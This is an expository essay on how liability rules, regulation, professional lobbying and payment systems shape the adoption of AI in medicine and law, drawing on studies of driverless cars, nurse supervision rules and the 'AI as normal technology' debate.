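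English law lets AI companies do more legal work. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only a few activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, so anyone may give general legal advice. A company can apply for authorisation as a law firm to conduct litigation. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Clients approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for what it produces. The system is not fully autonomous, but the regulator did not restrict it to internal work.

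### When a doctor overrules the AI, or doesn't

The standard of care creates an odd incentive for doctors who use assistive AI. A 2019 article by Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen classifies the possible outcomes by whether the AI recommends the usual treatment, whether the recommendation is right, and whether the doctor follows it.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
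|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment, right for the patient | No harm | Harm, doctor probably liable |
| Usual treatment, wrong for the patient | Harm, doctor probably not liable | No harm |
| Unusual treatment, right for the patient | No harm | Harm, doctor probably not liable |
| Unusual treatment, wrong for the patient | Harm, doctor probably liable | No harm |

A doctor is probably liable only when she departs from usual practice and the patient is harmed. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual treatment for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them, and that the wrong treatment always does harm. A doctor who always follows the AI harms ten patients and could be liable to all ten, while one who always rejects it harms 90 and is probably liable to none. A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would therefore ignore the AI, however accurate it was.

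Once most doctors follow the AI, its recommendation becomes the usual treatment, and the incentive reverses. A doctor could then be liable to 90 patients if she rejects the recommendation, but to none if she follows it. This would discourage her from overruling the AI even in the ten cases where it is wrong.

Doctors may run less risk in following an unusual AI recommendation than the table implies, because experiments suggest that jurors do not apply the standard of care so strictly. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults short accounts of a doctor who had harmed a patient after getting advice from an AI. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting it.

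Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the version about a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, compared with about 73% when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. The patient's lawyer can use the AI's stored output as evidence, much as lawyers used the time-stamps in electronic records. This gives radiologists a reason to agree with the AI against their own judgement, or not to use it.

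Unlike real jurors, who hear experts and deliberate together, mock jurors read a page or two and decide alone. Most malpractice claims also end without a trial. But there are few real cases to learn from. In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reported finding only 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software of any kind. Legislators haven't settled the matter either. States considered about 20 bills on AI liability in the first half of 2026, and Manatt Health found that none had passed.

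### What managers do when they read about regulation

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on how regulation affects plans to adopt AI. The experiment surveyed more than a thousand American managers in health care, transport and retail. A randomly chosen group read about a form of regulation before answering questions about their plans. The control group read about concerns such as bias, safety and privacy, but not about any rules, so the comparison separates the effect of mentioning regulation from the effect of general worry about AI.

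Managers who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed federal law covering AI in general, planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes. Rules from a specific agency such as the FDA had a smaller effect. Regulation reduced planned adoption in health care and retail but not in transport. It also led managers to shift money from training staff and buying AI software to developing an AI strategy.

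The effect was stronger among firms with revenue below $10 million, even though the proposed Act applied mainly to firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts or data on more than a million people. Small firms may have expected the rules to reach them eventually, or the subject may simply have put them off. Some hospitals seem to have reacted similarly to electronic discovery rules that barely applied to them.

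The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between states. But the survey recorded managers' intentions a few minutes after they read a paragraph, and managers can easily change their plans. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and a manager whose staff already use AI every day might react much less to news of a bill in Congress.

### Who pays when nobody reviewed the case

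When a doctor relies on an AI and harms a patient, the patient usually sues the doctor or the hospital. CPI explains that the learned-intermediary doctrine gives the AI's maker some protection, because it makes a properly warned doctor responsible for telling patients about a product's risks. With autonomous AI, there may be no doctor between the maker and the patient, so this defence should be much weaker.

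The patient still has to show that somebody was at fault or that the product was defective. In the example of the 1,000 eye examinations, the program missed 26 people with disease, but the FDA had accepted that error rate, and a specialist would have missed some of them too. A patient who lost her sight after such a miss might find it hard to prove a defect, though a case against a careful doctor would have been just as hard.

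The rules for autonomous AI mostly make the company liable. Utah's agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue Doctronic and requires the company to protect the state agencies involved from claims. Under the Cicero bill, a licensed AI company would owe its patients a professional duty and would have to carry malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's. But the bill would also let a state cap damages for pain and suffering while a company is in the sandbox, except in cases such as gross negligence. The physician who serves as the company's medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's mistakes.

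Insurance costs could determine which autonomous services survive. Nolla's starting price comes to about $60 a year. If a similar service harmed one patient in 10,000 each year and the average claim cost $300,000, the insurer would need $30 a year per patient just to cover claims, half of Nolla's starting price. If the service harmed one patient in 100,000, the insurer would need $3. A cheap service therefore needs either a very low rate of serious errors or a legal rule that leaves patients to bear some of the cost of harm.

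The European Union is making it easier to sue software makers. For products sold after 9 December 2026, its new liability rules treat software as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but a court can presume these in some technically complex cases.

### Driverless cars

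Companies already answer for decisions that driverless cars make without human review, and autonomous medicine is approaching the same point. Legal authority is also divided much as it is in medicine, with the federal government setting safety standards for vehicles and states deciding who may drive them.

States regulate driverless cars differently. In California a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars without a driver and another to offer them to the public. It needs separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers, and must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Texas required no special permit for driverless cars until 2026.

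Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Through June its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

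This is a company's analysis of its own cars, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but the difference is too large for that choice to explain all of it. There are too few miles to compare deaths reliably. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

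A low average crash rate did not prevent the ban, and arguably it shouldn't have. A car can be safer than human drivers on ordinary journeys and still make a dangerous mistake that almost no person would make. Every car in the fleet may make the same mistake. A medical AI that outperforms doctors on average could have the same problem with an unusual drug interaction.

California could respond narrowly because its permits let it restrict where the cars drive. Medical regulators can similarly limit an AI to certain drugs or conditions, as Utah has done, but they would find it much harder to judge when to relax those limits. A crash is usually obvious within seconds, while harm from renewing a prescription that a doctor would have stopped may take years to appear and may never be traced to the renewal.

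## How economists explain professional resistance, 2000 to 2026

Most members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop an AI from renewing prescriptions, citing safety. Doctors also earn money from renewals. Economists who study professional resistance have mostly looked at income and power, because these help predict what a group will oppose and when. A profession with a financial interest in a rule can still have a good safety argument for it.

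In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that fear of losing income does not fully explain why powerful groups block technology. A group that controls the government could allow the technology and tax some of the gains, which might leave it richer. It has a stronger reason to block a technology that would also weaken its hold on power, because without power it could not make anyone compensate it for its losses. They were writing about national elites, such as the rulers of nineteenth-century Russia, but a medical association faces a similar problem, since it would have less bargaining power once AI had taken over much of its members' work.

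### Comin and Hobijn's lobbying study

In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) tried to measure how much lobbying slows the spread of technology. In their model, the maker of an old technology can raise the cost of a new one by paying legislators to regulate it heavily, but only under certain conditions.

One condition is that the new technology is not overwhelmingly better than the old one. Suppose it yields d times as much output from the same inputs, and regulation multiplies its cost by r. Buyers still choose it if d is at least r^α, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to inputs. If α is 0.5 and regulation doubles the cost, a technology that is at least 1.41 times as productive spreads anyway.

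The other condition is that the barrier is cheap to obtain. Legislators will pass the regulation only if the payment covers their political costs:

payment ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

Here b is the value to legislators of a period in office, β reflects their chance of staying in office after passing the regulation, and S is the immediate cost of passing it. Suppose b is $10 million and S is $3 million. A dictatorship with no risk of losing office (β = 1) will sell the barrier for $3 million. In a democracy where voters would punish the legislators, reducing β to 0.8, the price is $7 million. A company that expects to earn $5 million from the delay would therefore buy the barrier in the dictatorship but not in the democracy.

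Comin and Hobijn's main example is the railway in nineteenth-century China. China was an autocracy, and boats already carried coal and grain on its rivers and canals, so railways offered only a moderate improvement. Boat owners opposed them, as did officials who profited from shipping grain paid as tax. Opponents blew up bridges, and railway companies had trouble getting permits or had to use Chinese materials. By 1899 China had 829 km of track. Spain, with about a nineteenth of China's area, had roughly 13 times as much. Spain had also been autocratic for much of the period, but it had few navigable rivers and so no strong canal lobby. Belgium had many canals but was democratic, and it also built railways quickly.

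China differed from Spain and Belgium in many other ways. For example, many Chinese officials feared that railways would help foreign powers, a concern unrelated to protecting boats.

In a broader test, Comin and Hobijn used data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries from 1788 to 2001. They had no direct measure of lobbying, so they looked for a pattern that lobbying should produce. Technologies with a close predecessor should spread more slowly where governments are easy to lobby, because the predecessor's makers would profit from a delay, but ease of lobbying should make no difference to technologies far better than anything before them.

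Comin and Hobijn classed the telegraph as far better than its predecessor because it cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. They estimated that the telephone was only about three times as fast as the telegraph, so they classed it, like cars, trucks, aeroplanes and steamships, as having a close predecessor.

They then estimated how much more strongly four features of government affected technologies with close predecessors than those without, controlling for income, schooling, electricity production and each technology's normal progress over time.

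| Feature of government | Extra effect on technologies with a close predecessor | Same, after removing permanent differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, per point on a ten-point scale | +0.13 | +0.05, not significant |
| Military government | −1.19 | −0.49, not significant |
| Legislature's freedom to act, per point from 0 to 3 | −0.35 | −0.36 |
| Effectiveness of the courts, per point from 0 to 10 | +0.09 | no estimate possible |

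Most of the technologies are measured in logarithms, so an estimate of −1.19 means about 70% less use. All four estimates have the sign the model predicts, including the one for legislatures. A legislature that can act freely can also pass a barrier more easily, although people usually regard a strong legislature as a good thing.

Comin and Hobijn conclude that lobbying accounts for half of the variation in the use of technologies with close predecessors. They get this by dividing 0.46, the "dispersion" their estimates produce, by a total variance of 0.9. But 0.46 looks like a standard deviation, because multiplying the standard deviation of democracy scores (3.37) by the coefficient of 0.13 already gives 0.44. If so, the correct share is 0.46² divided by 0.9, or about a quarter.

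Even a quarter would be a large effect, but there are good reasons to doubt that lobbying caused all of it. When Comin and Hobijn used all four features together, an extra point of democracy was associated with 0.11 less use of technologies that had no close predecessor, and only 0.02 more use of those that did. The model predicts no effect on the first group and a clear positive effect on the second. The difference between the groups therefore has the predicted sign, but it comes almost entirely from the technologies without a close predecessor, which nobody should have been lobbying against.

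Comin and Hobijn also relied heavily on judgement to classify technologies. They counted trains as a close predecessor of aeroplanes because aeroplanes were less than five times as fast. They gave industrial robots no close predecessor, although by their account robots raised productivity at most fourfold, and they argue that robots also made new kinds of manufacturing possible. The results still hold under a stricter classification, which counts a predecessor only if producing it required large fixed costs, so that a few big producers could easily organise.

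The study is about companies that sell competing products. The only labour-saving technology it covers is robots, so it provides little evidence about workers who resist a tool that does their job. Doctors and lawyers fall between these companies and workers, because they sell a service that AI could replace. There are far too many of them to organise as easily as a few canal companies, but their associations and licensing boards help them do it.

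AI also differs from the model in who can lobby. In the model, the old producer buys its barrier before the new technology's makers exist. But AI companies already exist and some are very rich, so legislators may receive competing offers. According to Nonalgorithmic, lobbyists are organising campaigns in several states over bills such as the Cicero Institute's proposed licence for AI providers.

### When better AI turns supporters into opponents

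AI may help radiologists for years before it can replace them, whereas a railway competes with a canal from the day it opens. Fooken and colleagues built a model in 2026 to show how a profession could support AI at first and oppose it later, even if the only change was that the AI had improved.

Suppose a radiology practice earns a fee for each chest X-ray that a radiologist interprets. The practice's gain from using AI on an X-ray is:

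s(q) = B(q) − θx(q)

Here q is the AI's capability, B(q) is what the practice saves when AI helps with tasks such as measurement, and x(q) is the number of paid readings that AI replaces per X-ray. The profit on each reading, θ, is the fee minus the value of the radiologist's time.

Fooken and colleagues assume that AI can help with a report before it can write the whole report alone, because a radiologist can catch its mistakes while it is only helping. In their example:

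s(q) = 0.25Φ(q) − 0.5Φ(q − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. AI can help with a share Φ(q) of reports and can write a share Φ(q − 1) alone. If the fee is $100, the radiologist's time is worth $50 per reading, so the practice loses $50 of profit on each reading that AI replaces. AI saves the practice $25 on each report it can help with, including those it writes alone.

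| Capability q | AI can help with | AI can write alone | Saving per X-ray | Lost profit per X-ray | Gain per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | $3.97 | $1.14 | $2.83 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | $10.62 | $5.85 | $4.77 |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | $12.50 | $7.93 | $4.57 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | $18.84 | $18.84 | $0 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | $21.03 | $25.00 | −$3.97 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | $24.43 | $42.07 | −$17.64 |
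| Very high | 100% | 100% | $25.00 | $50.00 | −$25.00 |

The practice's gain peaks when q is about −0.19. Beyond that point, each improvement costs the practice more in lost readings than it saves. Once q passes about 0.69, the practice would be better off without AI.

Opposition depends on the type of AI. If the saving were $60 per report instead of $25, the practice would never oppose the technology, however good it became. Software that measures tumours mainly saves time, so radiologists should welcome it for longer than software that reports normal X-rays alone. Opposition also depends on how much more capable software must be to replace radiologists than to help them. If it needed two extra units of capability instead of one to write a report alone, opposition would start at a q of about 1.97.

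The next step is political. A policymaker, such as Medicare or a private insurer, decides in what share of cases to pay for care that uses AI. It cares about patients, who pay for care through taxes and premiums, but doctors can influence it through lobbying or official advisory roles. The resulting shortfall in adoption is:

patients' preferred share − actual share = −s(q) / (λk)

Here λ is the weight the policymaker gives to patients compared with doctors, and k measures how quickly the benefit of AI falls as it spreads to less suitable cases. In the example, λ is 0.75 and k is 2. As AI capability, q, rises from 0 to 2, the share of cases in which patients would want AI rises from 45% to 52%, but the share in which it is used falls from 48% to 40%. At low capability, doctors want more AI than patients do, and their influence leads to slightly too much of it. At high capability, doctors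 want less AI than patients do, so better AI can widen the gap between what patients want and what they get.

If the policymaker also decides how many AI reports a radiologist must review, it can win the profession's support by requiring more reviews than patients would choose. In the example, it requires about 17 extra reviews per 100 cases, which earn the practice about $8.33 per case. Patients lose about $5.56 per case, less than the practice earns, because the extra reviews still have some medical value. Paying doctors the $8.33 directly would cost patients the full amount, and voters might notice it more easily.

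These reviews raise adoption by about three percentage points and move the point at which AI becomes underused from a q of 0.69 to 1.01. But patients pay for them in every case that uses AI. In this example, patients would always be better off if an independent body set the review requirement, even though adoption would be lower.

The way doctors are paid changes the result. A clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient gets no extra fee for a review, which still takes a doctor's time. It gains from AI that replaces readings, and may even want fewer reviews than patients need. Fooken and colleagues mention Denmark, where hospital doctors are salaried and researchers have evaluated AI that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. A Danish radiologist doesn't lose a fee when AI does a reading, but might still worry about her job or her next pay negotiation, which the model doesn't include.

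Nobody has estimated this theory with real data. Its numbers are illustrative, and some of its assumptions strongly affect the results. If hospitals kept the savings from cases that AI handled alone, radiologists would start to oppose it at a q of about 0.07 instead of 0.69. The gap in adoption might not widen if better AI quickly spread to more complicated cases, where it still needed a doctor's help.

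The value of θ also depends on what else a radiologist could do with her time. If she has a long backlog, she can replace a reading lost to AI with another at the same fee, so she loses almost no income. American radiologists are in high demand and their pay has risen, so their financial reason to oppose AI is probably weaker than the example suggests. That reason could become much stronger if AI cleared the backlog.

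The two models differ on whether a technology can become too good to block. In Comin and Hobijn's model it can, because buyers choose it despite the extra cost. In the model of Fooken and colleagues, an insurer decides what to cover, so a patient's preference matters only as far as the insurer considers it. A profession's power to block a very good technology therefore depends partly on whether customers can buy it themselves.

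### What medical associations have asked for

The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the FDA in June 2020. According to Fooken and colleagues, the two groups supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a doctor's confirmation. They also opposed systems that would pick out normal scans so that radiologists would not have to read them.

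The model predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it from radiologists who cared only about safety, since a doctor can catch an assistant's mistakes. Fooken and colleagues avoid attributing motives to anyone.

Computer-aided detection in mammography is perhaps better evidence that payment matters. The software marked suspicious areas on breast scans, which radiologists still interpreted and billed for. The FDA approved it in 1998, and it spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001. Large studies later found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate. That fits the prediction that doctors' influence can lead to too much assistive technology, though hospitals may have adopted it because they expected it to work.

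In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, reports that the AMA also called for regulations requiring doctors to lead any use of AI in health care. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, describes an August framework in which the AMA insists that doctors remain central to patient care.

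In October the association was more open to AI taking over clinical functions. Its new framework, quoted in Nonalgorithmic, would have AI systems earn clinical authority "through evidence" and keep it by continuing to perform well. The framework allows for a kind of licence, but only for a defined clinical job. In November the AMA set a firmer limit on licensing AI in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, whose answer is "Not AI".

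June's policy is hard to reconcile with October's framework, since an AI that has earned authority to do a clinical job would presumably make some decisions. But the association is clearly not demanding a ban on everything that might replace doctors' work. A lot depends on how much evidence it would want and who would judge that evidence. If practising doctors set the standard, they could keep raising it as the AI improved.

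A better test of the theory would compare doctors who do the same work under different payment systems. If radiologists who earn a fee per reading opposed autonomous AI much more than salaried ones, concern about safety alone could hardly explain the difference. The associations' statements don't allow this comparison, because each association represents doctors with many kinds of contract.

### Nurses who work without a doctor's supervision

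A rule that a doctor must review an AI's work resembles the older rules that require doctors to supervise nurses. Many American states have relaxed the supervision rules for nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and treat patients. Researchers can therefore study what happened to prices and patients.

Morris Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that stricter supervision rules for nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16%. A 2018 study by Jeffrey Traczynski and Victoria Udalova found that patients got more routine care when nurse practitioners could work independently. However, a 2022 study cited by Fooken and colleagues found no clear change in the number of patients treated. Supervision rules seem to make care more expensive, but relaxing them does not always increase the amount of care patients get.

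The best-known safety study is about nurses who give anaesthetics. From 2001, Medicare let states drop its requirement that a doctor supervise them, and 14 states had done so by 2005. Brian Dulisse and Jerry Cromwell found no evidence that deaths or complications in hospital rose as a result. The nurse anaesthetists' professional association, also an interested party, funded the study.

Other evidence supports the doctors. David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, where whether a patient saw a nurse practitioner or a doctor depended partly on who was on duty. On average, nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients did worse. But performance varied more within each profession than between the two, so a licence was a fairly crude guide to who would treat a patient well.

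Benjamin McMichael, whom Fooken and colleagues cite, found in 2017 that political spending by doctors' groups influenced state laws on what other health workers may do. His study provides more direct evidence on lobbying than anything in Comin and Hobijn's data because it measures the spending. But groups that spend more probably also present their safety arguments to legislators more often, so those arguments may explain some of the influence.

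These studies make it reasonable to ask for evidence that a supervision rule protects patients, but they can't show that unsupervised AI is safe. A nurse who is unsure can ask a colleague, and her mistakes affect only her own patients. The same error in a program could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed.

### Lawyers and the billable hour

Lawyers have also used licensing law against software. In 1999 a committee appointed by the Texas supreme court won a federal court ruling that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people prepare wills and other documents, was practising law without a licence. Within months, the Texas legislature changed the law to permit such programs if they clearly stated that they were no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

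In 2022 the American Bar Association reaffirmed its opposition to letting non-lawyers own law firms. Most states ban such ownership, a less visible barrier that makes it hard for an AI company to set up its own law firm and employ a few lawyers to supervise the software. The association argues that outside owners would put profit ahead of clients. This is a real risk, but lawyers who own their firms also have to make a profit.

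The association is much more favourable to assistive AI. In its 2024 ethics opinion, it lets lawyers use generative AI if they understand its limits and check its output. It also tells lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they actually spend.

Even AI that only assists lawyers can reduce their income if they bill for the hours they work. Suppose a contract takes ten hours at $300 an hour, and AI cuts this to four. A lawyer who bills by the hour now earns $1,200 instead of $3,000, unless she can fill the other six hours with paid work. A lawyer who charges a fixed fee of $3,000 keeps the fee and gains six free hours. So we might expect lawyers who bill by the hour to resist AI earlier than radiologists, who still collect the full fee when AI helps them read a scan faster. The rapid growth in lawyers' use of AI suggests that many have enough other work or fear losing clients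 to faster firms.

### The professions' own case

The professions' safety argument is strongest when nobody knows how an AI will perform at a new site. The radiology associations told the FDA that performance could vary between sites. Suppose a program misses 1% of collapsed lungs at the hospital that tested it, but 5% at another hospital with older scanners. A national average would hide the difference, but a radiologist who reads every scan might catch many of the extra misses.

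Fooken and colleagues accept this point. In their model, patients would choose some reviews to guard against uncertain performance, and doctors' influence adds more. But we can't observe how many reviews patients would choose, so a doctor can call almost any review a sensible precaution and a critic can call it a way of protecting fees.

Variation between sites also doesn't justify reviewing every case indefinitely. The second hospital could have radiologists check the program's first few thousand readings, then reduce the checks if the program did well and stop using it if it did badly. The AMA's October framework seems compatible with this approach. A rule that requires a doctor's signature however well the AI performs is harder to defend by citing variation between sites.

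Professional review may also protect patients less than it seems to. In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists who received an AI's predictions did not make better diagnoses on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists tended to give its predictions too little weight. A doctor who wrongly overrules a correct program adds an error. Review could still prevent rare but very serious mistakes, which an average doesn't show.

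Accountability is a separate argument, because a patient may want someone to answer for a decision even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than a doctor. Azra Bihorac of Nonalgorithmic also thinks that illness makes people vulnerable in a way that calls for a relationship with another person. Better accuracy wouldn't answer that objection, though a patient who only needs a routine prescription may not share it.

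The AMA's liability brief of October 2026 proposes dividing responsibility for harm involving AI according to who had the authority, information and ability to prevent it. Developers would answer for how they design the AI, hospitals for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. This would give an injured patient someone to hold responsible without requiring a doctor to review every case. It would also protect doctors from blame for decisions they had no real chance to check.

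## Whether AI will repeat the old lags or bypass them, 2023 to 2026

A profession can delay AI only while its members control something patients or clients need, through a required signature, for example, or a seat on a licensing board. Forecasters disagree about how long that control will last. Some expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while others think people will go around the rules. The history of older technologies partly supports both views.

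### The case for repetition

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will repeat the old lags, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its big economic effects to take decades. After researchers invent a method and companies turn it into products, people still have to start using the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. A sudden improvement in AI models does little to speed up those later steps.

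In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, Epic, which sells electronic health record software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

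*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that diffusion would remain slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Even a critique of it, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that diffusion in safety-critical work is slow.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters. A hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff before it could use a sepsis predictor, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot by herself. This is a good objection to the list of 50 uses, but it doesn't show whether hospitals will let a chatbot make decisions.

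Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement". They added that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their position. Their position is consistent, but only evidence about AI use can count against it.

Eli Dourado had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, which went through the economy sector by sector. Local land-use policy drives up the cost of housing in big cities. New power lines and wind farms face years of permits and lawsuits. The United States had banned supersonic flight over its territory for 50 years. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and telemedicine had not become widespread until the pandemic. Better software removes none of these obstacles.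 Dourado expected AI to transform the media, which needs no permits but makes up perhaps 2% of the world economy.

His list combines several kinds of obstacle. He attributes most of the rise in trial costs to dysfunction within the industry, which a change in the law might not fix. Telemedicine does fit his argument, but Medicare's payment rules probably held it back more than licensing did.

### Who may sign

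AI could repeat the old lags even if it were reliable. If a program never made a mistake about blood-pressure drugs, a pharmacist in most states still couldn't fill its prescription until a licensed person signed it, and the next version of the program would need the same signature. Similarly, a telephone company couldn't use radio frequencies until the FCC licensed it, however much handsets improved.

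*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) extends the argument to people whose judgement we may want to keep. If AI lets lawyers file many more motions, a judge still has to read them. She can either take longer to decide or delegate more to her assistants, but delegating may lower the quality of her decisions.

But requiring a professional's signature limits output only by the time she spends checking and signing. If that takes a share r of the time she now spends on a case, and AI does the rest instantly, she can handle 1/r times as many cases, which is five times as many if r is 20% and 20 times as many if r is 5%. Unless the law also specifies how carefully she must check, requiring her signature still allows very large gains. At the extreme, she approves whatever the program produces, and the AI is legally an assistant but in practice makes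 the decisions.

### Asking AI directly

The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of adoption, and that many of them won't ask an institution first. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also cites patients who tell each other online to skip the doctor.

Home computers spread outside the rules, since nobody needed permission to buy one. The Liverpool company that ran electric cables over the rooftops also avoided the rules, but it stayed small until the law changed. Online pharmacies are a worse precedent for bypassing regulation, because Congress restricted their sales of controlled drugs in 2008.

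Consumers can do more without a professional in law than in medicine, because an American can usually represent herself in court but can't write her own prescription. Curl and colleagues describe lawsuits over unpaid debts, in which more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. A chatbot could explain the form used to respond. But when the non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help New Yorkers with these forms, it had to ask a federal court to protect it from the state's rules on practising law. The court agreed, but an appeals court threw out the order because the judge had applied the wrong legal test.

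A reader of AI as Normal Technology described a friend who had drafted a document with a chatbot and paid a lawyer only to check it. AI as Normal Technology agreed that AI will probably make simple jobs such as wills cheaper. People can get this work directly from a chatbot partly because nobody has yet blocked it, but bar associations or private individuals could sue the AI companies for practising law, and might win.

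### AI in software that is already installed

After the HITECH subsidy, nearly every American hospital had an electronic record system. Suppliers can now add AI to these systems, which took decades to install, so AI has a head start that the systems themselves never had. Epic offered its sepsis tool through its record software, and the tool's failure shows that bad tools can spread this way too.

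Default settings may matter more than availability in getting people to use a feature. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of users chose one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Similarly, if a hospital has AI draft every visit note unless the doctor objects, doctors will probably use it much more than if the hospital only adds a button for requesting a draft.

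The textile mill at Taftville switched to electric motors but ran its looms as before, which is a historical reason not to expect much from this route. Adding AI to an otherwise unchanged hospital might similarly count as adoption but achieve little.

### Compliance work

If rules slow the adoption of technology by creating paperwork, AI that does the paperwork should reduce the delay. The history of early computers supports this idea, because insurers used them to keep the records that regulators required.

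The history of electronic documents in lawsuits suggests the opposite. Software made documents easier to search, but there were far more of them, and each side could raise its opponent's costs by demanding too many or handing over too many. Curl and colleagues cite an estimate that lawyers hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on cause is thin, and companies may simply have faced more or bigger lawsuits.

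The difference probably depends on whether the paperwork goes to a supervisor who wants a correct form and is satisfied when she gets one, or to an opponent who responds with more work. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI*, one reader suggested using language models to mass-produce letters supporting new housing, but conceded that this could become an arms race.

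A friendly regulator can also become a bottleneck. Suppose an agency can review 100 applications a year, and AI raises the number it receives from 90 to 150. After two years, 100 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits a year for a review. The agency would need to use AI too to keep up. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* points out that adopting AI also creates compliance work, such as checking for errors.

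### AI that helps with its own integration

Older technologies needed experts to install them, but Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to become more like a colleague. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* describes his idea of "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that use a computer as a person does. A company would give such a system an account and some instructions, as it would a new remote employee, and wouldn't have to rebuild its software first. If he is right, the slow adoption of today's tools is weak evidence of how fast their successors will spread.

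A shortage of expertise delayed earlier technologies. Few architects could lay out an electric factory, and hospitals with good access to computing skills benefited more from electronic records. AI could plausibly supply much of that expertise. But factory owners also delayed because their old buildings still worked, and better advice wouldn't have made replacing them profitable.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that companies will need a lot of expensive customisation to turn a few general systems into many specialised ones. Its evidence comes from computer vision, where each use often needs its own training data, so the paper may overstate the problem for a system that can learn a task by reading a manual. The harder obstacle is that organisations never write down much of what their staff know. A drop-in AI worker would also lack a licence, so although it could do much of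 a paralegal's job on its first day, it couldn't represent the client in court.

### New firms and other countries

Japanese weaving firms that had never owned a steam engine went straight to electric motors, and Japan and Scandinavia had cellular telephones before America did. A clinic or law firm that starts with AI would similarly have no old routines to replace. Countries may also compete to adopt AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, America and China set up special economic zones that remove some of the obstacles to adoption, as dkalish recounts in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*.

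Telemedicine is the main case against this. A new company could hire doctors anywhere, but it needed licences in the states where its patients lived. An AI clinic in a special zone would face the same problem as soon as it treated someone outside the zone.

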